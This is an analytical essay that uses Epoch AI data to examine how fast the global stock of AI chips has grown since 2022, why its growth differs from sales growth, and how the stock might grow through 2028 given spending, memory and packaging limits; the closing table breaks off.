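The sales column shows 4.6x for 2023 instead of 6x because it compares whole years, and sales were still low in early 2023. Some of the surge appears in the 2024 figure because sales in January 2024 were already well above the 2023 average. The 2024 total would have been considerably higher than 2023's even if quarterly sales had stayed flat from then on.

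The 5.6x stock growth in 2023 is the least reliable figure in the table, because the count leaves out chips sold before 2022. Adding the rough starting stock of 210,000 H100e estimated earlier would lower it to 3.6x, but would lower 2024 growth only slightly, from 4.4x to 4.0x.

The 2024 growth figure is probably too high because Epoch's table leaves out earlier chips from AMD, Amazon and Huawei. These companies enter the table only in 2024, adding 1.26 million H100e. For Nvidia and Google alone, sales grew 3.1x that year and the stock grew 3.6x. The whole stock probably grew between 3.6x and 4.4x.

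Epoch AI expected the late entries to make little difference to its growth rate, reasoning that the other designers accounted for less than 10% of chip production in early 2024. In its table, however, they account for 25% of the H100e sold in the first quarter of that year. More than half of that 25% was Amazon's, and Epoch trusts its Amazon estimate least.

For 2025, the yearly rule, which gives next year's stock growth from this year's and the growth of sales, can be compared with Epoch's own figures. Stock growth of 4.4x in 2024 and sales growth of 2.7x in 2025 give

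1 + 2.7 × (1 − 1/4.4) = 3.1

Starting from 3.6x instead gives just under 3x. Both results agree with You's statement that the stock tripled. This shows that Epoch's stock and sales figures are roughly consistent with each other, but it doesn't test a theory about the chip market, since the rule is only arithmetic.

These figures don't match exactly. Subtracting the 6.88 million at the end of 2024 from 20 million leaves sales of 13.1 million, which is 2.5 times the 2024 total, not 2.7 times. Rounding or changes to the dataset after January could explain the difference.

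### Stock growth since the surge

The quarterly figures below show the slowdown in more detail. Each is the stock at the end of the month divided by the stock a year earlier.

| Twelve months to | All designers | Nvidia and Google only |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 5.6x | 5.6x |
| March 2024 | 6.2x | 5.7x |
| June 2024 | 5.6x | 4.8x |
| September 2024 | 4.8x | 4.0x |
| December 2024 | 4.4x | 3.6x |
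| March 2025 | 3.8x | 3.4x |
| June 2025 | 3.5x | 3.3x |
| September 2025 | 3.3x | 3.3x |

In the column for all designers, growth falls steadily from early 2024, partly because the first sales of designers added to the table that year made growth look faster at the start. Growth for Nvidia and Google alone drops quickly until the end of 2024 and then stays close to 3.3x.

It stopped falling because their sales growth picked up again. As Blackwell replaced Hopper, the two companies' combined sales in each of the first three quarters of 2025 were about 3.1 times those of a year earlier. Their stock was therefore growing only slightly faster than their sales, and new Blackwell chips contributed more to the 3.3x than the 2023 surge did.

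By September 2025, the compute stock across all chip designers was also growing 3.3x a year, the same rate as Epoch's January headline figure. The headline figure therefore fairly describes the stock's growth over the latest twelve months then available, although Epoch had fitted its trend to different data.

### The 2.6x figure for the year to mid-2026

Growth was slower by mid-2026. The 2.6x figure mentioned earlier for the stock comes from *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Jason Li of Epoch AI (November 2026). It is close to the 2.5x figure for sales only by coincidence.

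The rule gives a similar figure for 2026 as a whole. If the stock tripled in 2025 and sales grow 2.5x in 2026, the stock should grow by a factor of 1 + 2.5 × 2/3, or about 2.7.

The stock grew 3.5x in the year to June 2025. Under the rule, sales growth of 2.5x would have made the stock grow 2.8x in the following year, slightly more than the 2.6x Li found. His figure implies that sales grew only about 2.2x. This estimate is rough, because it combines Epoch's January data with a result from November, and Epoch revised the dataset in between.

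A slowdown of that kind would fit Epoch AI's remark that sales growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch suggests this could be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

### How much of the growth came from the surge

If sales growth has slowed again, comparing stock growth with sales growth no longer isolates the effect of the 2023 surge. A better way is to compare the actual history with one of steady sales growth, as in the invented example. If sales had grown 2.5x a year all along and reached the same 534,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2023, the stock at the end of that year would have been 2.61 million H100e instead of 1.57 million.

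Adding the missing million or so to each later total, while keeping sales after 2023 the same, shows how fast the stock would have grown without the surge.

| Period | Stock growth | Stock growth without the surge |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 (Nvidia and Google only) | 3.6x | 2.6x |
| 2025 | 2.9x | 2.7x |
| Year to mid-2026 | 2.6x | 2.5x |

The surge raised stock growth by about 1.0x in 2024 but by only about 0.1x in the year to mid-2026. Chip companies had sold roughly 33 million H100e by mid-2026 (the January table's 12.6 million for mid-2025, multiplied by 2.6), and the missing million was about 3% of that total.

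The shortfall of one million H100e is probably an overestimate, because chips from before 2022 would account for part of it. With the same starting stock of 210,000 H100e, the shortfall would be about 0.8 million, and the surge would have had a smaller effect in every period.

If sales grew only 2.2x in the year to mid-2026, the stock still grew noticeably faster than sales. But most of that gap would come from the more recent slowdown in sales growth, after Blackwell had pushed sales up quickly in late 2024 and early 2025.

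### Why inference capacity grew 4.6x

Li's headline figure of 4.6x instead estimates how much agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, all the chips sold to date could handle. It uses an index that Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index measures how well chips perform inference, which means running a trained model, and accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed.

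Inference capacity grew faster than 8-bit computing power because Blackwell chips improved on earlier chips more in inference capacity than in 8-bit speed. According to the Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a GB300, a Blackwell Ultra chip in Nvidia's large server systems, has 8 times the inference capacity of an H200. Its peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times that of an H200. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up half of the compute stock but about 73% of inference capacity.

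Total inference capacity also grew faster than the additions to it. The total grew 4.6x, while the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. If yearly additions kept growing 3.3x, then under the rule the total would grow about 3.6x in the following year.

Epoch expects a slowdown here too. It estimates that the next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, will multiply inference capacity per chip by only about 2.2. The index is also a less certain guide to real work than H100e. When Epoch checked it with a model called Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. If older chips come closer to their predicted performance, the 4.6x is too high.

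### How long each doubling took

The stock's doublings can also be timed directly from the January table, assuming even sales within each quarter. The last row is less precise because it uses Li's 2.6x.

| Stock (H100e) | Reached doubled level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million to 2 million | February 2024 | 4.7 months |
| 2 million to 4 million | July 2024 | 5.5 months |
| 4 million to 8 million | February 2025 | 6.4 months |
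| 8 million to 16 million | September 2025 | 7.4 months |
| 16 million to 32 million | around June 2026 | about 9 months |

Doubling times increase less regularly when the same companies are counted throughout. For Nvidia and Google alone, the first three doublings took 5.1, 6.8 and 6.6 months. Their doubling time hardly changed between early 2024 and spring 2025, so the longer times in the table for that period come largely from chip designers whose coverage begins in 2024.

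The five doublings took an average of 6.6 months each, close to the seven months in Epoch's January headline. But the average includes the fast growth right after the surge, and the latest doubling took about nine months.

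## Chips the count leaves out or counts too early

Those doubling times describe the chip sales Epoch has counted, which differ from the stock of chips actually running. Epoch's count leaves out some running chips, namely those from before 2022 and early ones from AMD, Amazon and Huawei. It also includes chips that aren't running because they have broken down or are still waiting to be installed.

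The gaps mostly affect the 3.3x figure and any growth rate calculated from the stock. They have little effect on the 2.5x growth figure for sales since 2024, which compares sales with sales over a period when Epoch had data on all the major designers.

### Chips sold before 2022

Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the count starts in 2022 because chips probably last three to six years and sales have grown quickly, so chips sold since then make up nearly all of today's Nvidia stock. Leaving out earlier chips still overstates growth measured from 2022, because the count begins at zero and so rises too fast in its first years.

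Neither published trend has this problem, because Epoch fitted both to sales. It appears when someone divides one year's total by another's. The counted stock rose from 0.28 million H100e at the end of 2022 to about 20 million at the end of 2025, an average of 4.1x a year. If E is the missing earlier stock in millions, the average falls to 3.3x when

(20 + E) / (0.28 + E) = 3.3³ = 35.9

which gives an E of about 0.28. So 280,000 H100e of older chips, roughly as much as the count shows for all of 2022, would be enough to bring the average down to the headline figure.

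Epoch AI's older Nvidia series, which has grown an average of 2.3x a year since 2019, gives some idea of whether those chips existed. Epoch AI took the mix of chips in a list of known data centres, which covers about 20% of Nvidia's data centre sales, and scaled it up each quarter until the estimated spending matched Nvidia's revenue. It also assumed that chips go into use three months after they are sold, and it subtracted chips that had probably failed.

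The series counts chips three months after they are sold, so by March 2022 it includes those sold by the end of 2021. Its total that month was 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, equivalent to about 420,000 H100 chips.

It is probably too high, though. Over the following four quarters, the series adds about 550,000 H100e, twice the 270,000 in the January table for Nvidia's 2022 sales. Prices may explain much of the difference. The older analysis assumes a chip's price falls 30% a year after launch, so the A100, which first shipped in 2020, costs about half as much by 2022. In the newer dataset, the A100 costs $10,000 to $15,000 in 2022 and 2023. At half the price, the same revenue implies twice as many chips. The 16-bit measure also overstates the compute of the older Volta chips, which make up a quarter of the total, because their matrix units have no faster 8-bit mode.

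The older series also probably puts too much of Nvidia's computing power in 2022 and too little in 2023. It shows the stock of Nvidia computing power growing 2.6x in 2022, 1.7x in 2023 and 2.7x in 2024. Under the yearly rule, growth of 1.7x after 2.6x means that compute sales rose only about 10% in 2023, but Nvidia's compute revenue more than tripled in the fiscal year that covers most of 2023.

Halving the 420,000 to match the newer data gives 210,000 H100e, the same as the rough starting stock used earlier. This isn't independent confirmation, since that estimate relied on the growth rate of the same series. The two values still make a reasonable range for Nvidia:

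| Period | Counted stock growth | With 210,000 H100e added | With 420,000 H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.6x | 3.6x | 2.8x |
| 2024 | 4.4x | 4.0x | 3.7x |
| 2025 | 2.9x | 2.9x | 2.8x |
| Average, 2023 to 2025 | 4.1x | 3.4x | 3.1x |

The correction is very large for 2023 and almost disappears by 2025. With 420,000 H100e added for chips that Epoch did not count, the stock grows more slowly in 2023 than in 2024, instead of faster.

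Google's early chips add further uncertainty because Epoch's data on them begin in late 2022. According to the older analysis, TPUs might provide as much computing power as Nvidia's chips, but the January table suggests a smaller share. In the first quarter of 2023, Google's new TPUs had 27% of the computing power of Nvidia's new chips. At that ratio, TPUs would raise the 210,000 to about 270,000 H100e, and the stock's average growth would be 3.3x. If TPUs had matched Nvidia's chips, it would be 3.1x. I think 3.3x is a plausible average for the stock's growth over those three years, give or take a few tenths.

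### AMD, Amazon and Huawei before 2024

The three designers that enter the data in 2024 are a bigger problem for the 3.3x trend, because their arrival changes the sales series itself. Epoch AI calls the effect on growth "likely minimal", but in its own table the three designers' share is above the 10% it assumed, whichever way one measures production:

| Designer, Q1 2024 | Chips | H100e | Estimated spending |
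|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 690,000 | 571,000 | $15.4 billion |
| Google | 500,000 | 121,000 | $1.6 billion |
| Amazon | 375,000 | 132,000 | $0.5 billion |
| Huawei | 113,000 | 45,000 | $1.8 billion |
| AMD | 68,000 | 55,000 | $0.8 billion |
| Share of Amazon, Huawei and AMD | 32% | 25% | 15% |

(The spending column has no cost for Amazon's older chips, so 15% is slightly low.)

The Amazon entry is too high because Epoch estimated it before Amazon disclosed its Trainium2 total. Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates the correction to 23 March 2026. The new estimate for 2024 is about 300,000 Trainium2 chips, down from 500,000 in the January table, and between 200,000 and a million older Amazon chips. If Amazon received them evenly over the year, Amazon, AMD and Huawei would together account for 19% to 22% of first-quarter computing power. An even spread puts too many Trainium2 chips in the first quarter,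 because Trainium2 launched only late that year. But AMD and Huawei make up 12.6% of the quarter's total without Amazon, so the three designers' share was above 10% in any case.

In the table, total sales rise 1.7x from the last quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024. Sales of Nvidia and Google chips alone rise 1.3x, and the rest of the increase comes from the table starting to count other companies' chips.

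A trend line fitted across the jump turns it into growth. In the log-linear fit, each quarter affects the slope in proportion to its distance from the middle of the window. The 15 quarters from the start of 2022 to September 2025 run from t = −7 to t = 7, and the three designers appear only from t = 1 on. If they raise the logarithm of sales by an amount c in each of those seven quarters, the slope rises by

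c × (1 + 2 + … + 7) / 280 = c / 10

They raise sales by 21% to 36%, depending on the quarter, so c averages about 0.25. The slope therefore rises by 0.025 a quarter, or 0.1 a year, which multiplies the growth factor by about 1.1.

Refitting the January table with fewer designers gives the same result:

| Designers in the fit | Q1 2022 to Q3 2025 | Q1 2024 to Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 3.9x | 2.7x |
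| Nvidia and Google | 3.5x | 2.9x |
| Nvidia | 3.3x | 2.7x |

Epoch probably included the incomplete last quarter. With that quarter included, leaving out the three late designers lowers the trend from 3.4x to 3.1x, which is more than a minimal change.

The true figure is probably between 3.5x and 3.9x. If AMD, Amazon and Huawei had sold no chips before 2024, the jump would be real and 3.9x would be right. If their share had always been 25%, the fit would give about 3.5x. They did sell chips before 2024, but Epoch believes their share was smaller in earlier years.

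The second column and Epoch's 2.5x both start when the three designers enter, so the jump can't affect either figure. The three designers' combined sales grew roughly 2.1x a year, more slowly than those of Nvidia and Google combined, so including them slightly lowers growth.

For all five designers together, growth since 2022 is 1.4 times growth since 2024, but for Nvidia alone, or for Nvidia and Google, it is only 1.2 times. New coverage could therefore account for up to half of the apparent slowdown in the January data, measured on a logarithmic scale. The other half remains when coverage is nearly constant, so the 2023 surge is not an artefact of the dataset.

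Epoch AI does not track the in-house chips of Meta and Microsoft, Intel's Gaudi or the chips of start-ups such as Cerebras. It estimates that together they make up less than 10% of the world's stock. If the missing share were constant, it would not affect growth. Even if it had risen from nothing to 10% over three years, true growth would be 3.4x a year instead of 3.3x. Adding a small designer also has little effect. Cambricon's main chip is equivalent to 0.26 H100e, and the company sold about 110,000 of them in 2025, or 0.2% of that year's computing power.

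### Chips that have failed or been replaced

Epoch AI never removes a chip from the count. It acknowledges that the lifetime of AI hardware is controversial, but expects retirements to have little effect because newer chips far outnumber older ones.

Evidence on chip lifetimes varies a lot. For its older Nvidia series, Epoch AI drew on two studies. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed 18,688 Nvidia GPUs for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures per GPU. Grattafiori and colleagues (2024) reported 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about nine years between failures per GPU. Many failures are repairable, so the chips should last longer than either figure suggests. Epoch assumed an average lifetime of five years, then tried three and nine. The stock's growth rate was 2.3x in all three cases, although the estimated total was about a quarter lower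 with the three-year lifetime.

Scrapping old chips would hardly change the stock's growth. If the stock grows 2.7x in 2026, as the yearly rule suggests, it will be about 53 million H100e at the end of the year. Chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2023 total 1.57 million H100e, so scrapping every chip sold before 2024 would reduce that stock by 3%.

The effect on growth is even smaller, because the same rule would also have removed some chips a year earlier. If chips lasted exactly three years, all those from 2022 would be out of the count by the end of 2025, and all those from 2023 by the end of 2026. Growth in 2026 would be 2.62x instead of 2.67x.

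If sales had always grown 2.5x a year, chips more than L years old would make up 1 / 2.5^L of all chips ever sold, or 6.4% for three years and 0.4% for six. That share would stay constant, so removing those chips would lower the stock without changing its growth rate. After a surge in sales, old chips make up an even smaller share, which is why the bound for 2026 is 3% rather than 6.4%.

Old chips lose importance mainly because new ones outnumber them. In the older series, failures removed about a quarter of the Volta generation's computing power between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. Volta's share of the Nvidia total fell from 12% to 2%, and most of that drop would have happened even if no chips had failed.

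Retirements could also affect the sales figure, since some customers buy chips to replace old ones. But replacing all the computing power sold in 2022 would have taken only about 2% of 2025 sales.

All this depends on sales growing fast. If sales stayed flat and chips lasted three years, the stock would stop growing after three years, because each year's new chips would only replace the ones that wore out. If no chips were retired, the stock would keep growing by the same amount every year.

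### Chips sold but not yet running

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e. In Epoch AI's reference case, about 16 million of these were running. Josh You assumed that chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, so the chips running at the end of December are those sold by the end of September. With a delay of two quarters, the running total would be about 12 million H100e.

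Epoch based its estimate of the delay between sale and installation on a May 2025 statement by the cloud company CoreWeave that installation took about three months. The true delay may be longer, because Nvidia can record revenue before a cloud company receives the hardware, for example when it sells chips to a server manufacturer. Epoch also starts counting at different points for different chip designers. It counts Google's TPUs once Broadcom has made them. For Amazon, it relies on a statement that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or running.

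If chips always start running a fixed time after they are sold, the running stock equals the sold stock from that much earlier. When the sold stock grows at a steady rate, the running stock grows equally fast and remains a constant share of it. With growth of 2.6x a year and a delay of one quarter, that share is 79%. The sensitivity test in Epoch's older Nvidia series fits this. Changing the assumed delay from three months to one or six moved the total between 3 and 5 × 10²¹ operations per second, while growth stayed at 2.3x to 2.4x a year.

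When growth is slowing, though, the delay makes the running stock grow faster than the sold stock, because the running stock still reflects the earlier, faster growth. The sold stock grew 2.9x in 2025. If chips always start running one quarter after they are sold, the running stock grew 3.3x that year, as much as the sold stock grew in the year to September. Part of that difference comes from the slowdown after the surge, and part from the designers whose chips entered the count in 2024.

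A changing delay has a much stronger effect. If the delay lengthens by three months over a year, only nine months' worth of sold chips start running that year. With the total stock growing steadily at 2.6x a year, the running stock would then grow 2.0x. If the delay instead shortened from three months to one, fourteen months' worth of chips would start running in twelve months, and the running stock would grow 3.0x.

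The January table, together with You's 20 million for the end of 2025, gives these results for that year:

| Delay at end of 2024 | Delay at end of 2025 | Running, end of 2024 (H100e) | Running, end of 2025 (H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6.9 million | 20 million | 2.9x |
| One quarter | One quarter | 5.0 million | 16.5 million | 3.3x |
| Two quarters | Two quarters | 3.6 million | 12.6 million | 3.5x |
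| One quarter | Two quarters | 5.0 million | 12.6 million | 2.5x |
| Two quarters | One quarter | 3.6 million | 16.5 million | 4.6x |

The last two rows are extreme cases, but they show that a change in the delay could outweigh every other factor in this comparison for about a year. It could not do so for long, because the delay would have to keep growing or shrinking. The delay does not affect the 2.5x figure for sales, which includes chips that have not been switched on.

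The little direct evidence suggests a shorter delay. By late 2025, CoreWeave was putting new hardware into use "within weeks". If other companies sped up too, the stock of running chips grew faster than 3.3x that year. But CoreWeave is only one company, and a shortage of buildings or power could have lengthened the delay elsewhere.

Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, reaching about 760,000 H100e in May 2026. Those chips are running, and the doubling time is the same as in the January headline. But the record covers only the largest site at any time, so it can rise quickly just because companies put more of their chips in one place, and it does not show how fast total running compute is growing.

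## Sales growth since 2024 and the compute stock through 2028

Delays and missing chips can distort the compute stock's growth for a year or two, but over longer periods the stock's growth follows sales growth. A forecast for 2027 and 2028 therefore depends mostly on whether sales keep growing 2.5x a year. If they do, the stock will reach about 345 million H100e by the end of 2028, roughly 17 times its size at the end of 2025.

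### Signs of a slowdown

The further slowing in sales growth that Epoch AI mentions isn't statistically significant, but the trend covers only about ten quarters, so a real slowdown could go undetected. If growth had fallen evenly from 2.8x a year at the start of 2024 to 2.2x by mid-2026, every quarter's sales would still lie within about 5% of the best-fit straight line through the logarithms. Epoch's estimates aren't precise enough to reveal such a slight bend.

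Growth also looks slower in other figures. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's sales in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the total, which implies total sales of about 4.5 million. That is 2.4 times the total for the last quarter of 2024 in Epoch's January table. The rough estimate for the year to mid-2026 is lower still, at 2.2x, but both comparisons mix versions of the dataset, so the difference may not be real.

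Epoch's alternative explanation is a lull between chip generations, which would make the slowdown temporary. Late in a generation, most buyers have already switched to the newest chips, so compute sales grow only as fast as the number of chips sold, as Nvidia's did for most of 2024.

Nvidia's results for the quarter that ended on 25 October are the first to include Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. Total data centre revenue was $107.6 billion, 2.1 times as much as a year earlier and 21% more than in the previous quarter. That quarterly increase was about $19 billion, so Rubin accounts for nearly all of it.

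Nvidia's revenue grew 21% from the previous quarter. For its compute sales to keep up with the trend of 2.5x a year, or 26% a quarter, the average dollar had to buy about 4% more computing power than in the previous quarter. Rubin made up 19% of data centre revenue, so if nothing else changed, a dollar spent on Rubin had to buy about a fifth more computing power than a dollar spent on Blackwell. That seems achievable, since Epoch's prices imply that a B200 offers about 1.7 times as much 8-bit computing power per dollar as an H100. But Nvidia may have priced Rubin higher to cover the cost of memory, and data centre revenue also includes networking equipment. The results are consistent with a lull but don't prove there was one.

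### Google's chip shipments

Shipments of Google's TPUs suggest faster growth. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, reaching 2 million H100e. The number of chips shipped rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000, and the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful as in the second quarter.

If total sales had followed the 2.5x trend since late 2025, they would have risen from about 7.1 million H100e in the second quarter to 9.0 million in the third. The extra million H100e from Google's chips alone would account for more than half of that rise.

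But the doubling followed a flat period. Voronoi's figure for Google in the last quarter of 2025 is 976,000 H100e, about the same as Broadcom shipped in the second quarter of 2026. Over the three quarters, growth works out to about 2.6x a year, close to the trend for the whole market.

Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter, 3.2 times as much as a year earlier, and the company forecasts $21.7 billion for the next quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the AI business might double in 2027. That would be a marked slowdown in revenue growth, but compute growth would not necessarily slow, because chips keep getting faster. Broadcom has also begun production shipments of a new Google chip, the TPU 8i, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, and Tan claims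 that it performs at least as well as Rubin.

### Spending and performance per dollar

Compute sales equal spending on chips multiplied by performance per dollar, and their growth factors multiply in the same way. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.36x to 1.66x. If compute sales grow 2.5x a year, spending must grow about 1.7x a year (2.5 / 1.49).

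This division combines different periods, since the 2.5x covers 2024 to mid-2026 and the 1.49x covers the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The two figures also measure performance differently. For performance per dollar, Epoch multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation, so fast 4-bit arithmetic can raise a chip's measured performance. H100e counts only 8-bit speed. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a rack of GB300 chips has 1.5 times the 4-bit speed of a rack of GB200 chips, but Epoch's H100e ratio is the same for both generations of Blackwell.

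Epoch's quarterly data offer a way to check the spending figure directly. Adding up the spending on each chip gives these totals, in 2025 dollars:

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Spending growth | Growth in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1x | 1.2x |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6x | 1.9x |

A log-linear fit to the eight quarters of 2024 and 2025 gives spending growth of 1.7x a year, the same rate the division gives. So 1.7x is a fair average, but neither spending nor computing power per dollar grew steadily. Companies gained computing power mainly by spending more in 2024, and mainly by getting more of it per dollar in 2025, when Blackwell chips took over.

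The 2025 factors multiply to 3.1x, more than the 2.7x growth in H100e that year. Much of the difference is probably because the factors include credit for 4-bit speed. Measured in H100e, compute per dollar grew about 1.7x in 2025.

In 2026, the growth seems to have come mainly from spending again. Nvidia's data centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October. Blackwell chips already made up 79% of spending in the last quarter of 2025, so switching the rest to Blackwell could add little performance per dollar. If spending roughly doubled while performance per dollar barely improved, compute sales would have grown a little over 2x, in line with the 2.2x estimate for the year to mid-2026.

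The 2.5x trend looks steady, but it is therefore an average of quite different years. It will continue only if spending keeps rising quickly when chips improve slowly, and if Rubin and its successors improve substantially on earlier chips when spending slows.

### Packaging and memory supply

More spending adds computing power only if manufacturers can make more chips. An advanced AI chip needs a processor die, stacks of fast memory called high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor dies. AI chip companies could still take dies from makers of phones and other products, but almost no packaging or memory was left to take, so making more AI chips required a larger total supply of both.

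TSMC, the leading manufacturer, could package roughly 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. At the midpoints of these ranges, its packaging capacity grew 2.6x in 2024 and 1.9x in 2025.

Average packaging capacity in 2025 was about 2.1 times the 2024 average, while compute sales grew 2.7x. So each packaged wafer yielded about 1.3 times as much computing power, though this is approximate because chips ship about two months after packaging. If that yield keeps improving by 1.3x a year, sales growth of 2.5x requires packaging capacity to grow about 1.9x a year, as it did in 2025.

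Epoch AI describes packaging as the major bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but by late 2025 memory was perhaps the tightest limit. Memory's share of spending on chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. Micron, one of the three main memory suppliers, estimates that the market for high-bandwidth memory grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. If prices rose, the amount of memory sold grew by a smaller percentage.

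Nvidia has responded by reserving supply years ahead. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months. Nvidia attributes the latest increase mainly to memory contracts. It expects to use $203 billion of the $390 billion in its 2028 fiscal year, which roughly matches calendar 2027.

Nvidia currently keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs. At that margin, $203 billion of supplies would support about $800 billion of revenue, or 1.7 times the current annual pace. This estimate is very rough because suppliers may deliver late, costs may rise, and Nvidia may order more. Still, the supply contracts make a sudden halt in chip production during 2027 look unlikely.

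### Paying for the chips

The biggest buyers' capital spending has been growing faster than their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment. In Epoch AI's comparison of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, spending grew about 70% a year and cash flow about 23% from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 and reach 1.9 times cash flow two years later.

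Capital spending growth of 70%, or 1.7x, matches the growth in chip spending needed to sustain the 2.5x sales trend. The two rates needn't match exactly, because capital spending also pays for buildings and power equipment. But if chips keep a similar share of these companies' budgets, the companies will have to keep spending more than their cash flow to continue the trend.

Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that by November 2026, four of the five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle) were already spending more on capital projects than their operations brought in. On Epoch's trends, Google's parent, Alphabet, would not have reached that point until early 2027, and Meta not until the third quarter of 2027. The five companies together spent $230 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 2.2 times as much as a year earlier.

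The five companies can keep buying chips after their spending overtakes their cash flow, because they can use savings, borrow or issue shares. All five were still profitable when Epoch did its analysis. Google, Meta, Oracle and other AI companies have sold or priced more than $300 billion of shares in 2026. But chip purchases now depend more on what investors are willing to finance, which can change faster than a company's cash flow.

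Their willingness depends partly on revenue from AI, which had reached an annual pace of $345 billion by October, 4.2 times the level a year earlier. Demand for computing power doesn't look like the limit either, since Epoch AI estimated in May that the amount of text AI models process was growing about 10x a year. But Understanding AI notes that OpenAI's latest funding round raised $11 billion, well short of the $30 billion it wanted.

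Analysts' spending forecasts for 2027 are consistent with compute sales either continuing to grow 2.5x a year or slowing down. Expected AI capital spending for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026). For 2027, analysts expect the five companies to spend well over $1 trillion. Spending of $1 trillion would be 1.4x the 2026 figure and, with 1.49x better performance per dollar, would raise compute sales about 2.0x. Spending would have to reach about $1.2 trillion for sales to grow 2.5x.

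The research firm IDC made a more cautious forecast, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, that AI infrastructure investment would grow from $318 billion in 2025 to over $1 trillion by 2029, or about 1.3x a year. This too would imply sales growth of about 2x. Forecasters have underestimated this spending before, as the revision between January and July shows, so sales growth could exceed 2x.

### Four paths for the stock

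The paths below use the yearly rule to project the stock under different assumptions about sales growth from 2027 on. They all start from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and assume that sales grow 2.5x in 2026, which would bring the stock to about 53 million, 2.7 times its 2025 level. The second column divides sales growth by 1.49 to show how fast chip spending would have to grow.

| Sales growth per year, 2027 and 2028 | Spending growth needed | Stock growth in 2027 | Stock growth in 2028 | Stock at end of 2028 (H100e) |
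|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.0x | 2.9x | 3.0x | 453 million |
| 2.5x | 1.7x | 2.6x | 2.5x | 345 million |
| 2x | 1.3x | 2.3x | 2.1x | 253 million |
| 1x (flat) | 0.7x | 1.6x | 1.4x | 120 million |

If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock's growth rate barely changes, because by 2026 it is already close to its long-run level. If sales grow 3x a year, the stock at first grows more slowly than sales, and then its growth rate catches up. Faster stock growth in 2027 would therefore suggest that sales growth had increased, since the 2023 surge can no longer cause the stock to speed up.

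The limits on money and memory make the 2x and 2.5x paths the most plausible. The 2.5x path would need another year or two of spending growth like that of 2023 to 2025. The 3x path would need chip spending to double every year, or a larger gain in performance per dollar than the average since 2023. Either is possible, since Nvidia's data centre revenue has just doubled in a year and performance per dollar nearly doubled in 2025.

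If compute sales stayed flat, spending on chips would fall by a third each year, because computing power per dollar grows 1.49x a year. The stock would still more than double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, because companies would keep adding 33 million H100e a year.

The assumed sales growth in 2026 affects the size of the stock more than its later growth. If sales grow only 2.2x in 2026 and then 2.5x a year, the stock reaches 306 million H100e by the end of 2028 instead of 345 million. The stock grows 2.5x in 2027 instead of 2.6x. Likewise, if the estimates of the 2025 stock and sales are both 10% too high, every later total is also 10% too high, but the growth rates are unchanged.

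If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 274 million of the 345 million H100e would be running at the end of 2028. Installation may be getting faster. Nvidia says its largest customers put their first Rubin systems into production in about a month, twice as fast as with the previous generation.

Electricity supply could slow growth. According to Epoch AI, the computation that leading chips do per watt grows about 1.4x a year, so if computing power grew 2.5x a year, its electricity use would grow about 1.8x a year. The largest data centres take about two years to build, so companies would already have to be building many of the sites for chips they plan to install in late 2028.

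Some of that construction has financing. CRN reports that Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, plan to enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. If each chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 20 gigawatts would power 10 million chips. Those chips would total 25 million H100e if they averaged 2.5 H100e each, as Google's recent shipments did. That is less than a tenth of what the 2.5x path adds in 2027 and 2028, though more efficient chips would raise the share.

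### The cost of extending 3.3x

Applying the January growth factor of 3.3x to the stock gives a very different forecast:

| End of year | Stock growing 3.3x a year (H100e) | Stock if sales grow 2.5x a year (H100e) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 20 million | – |
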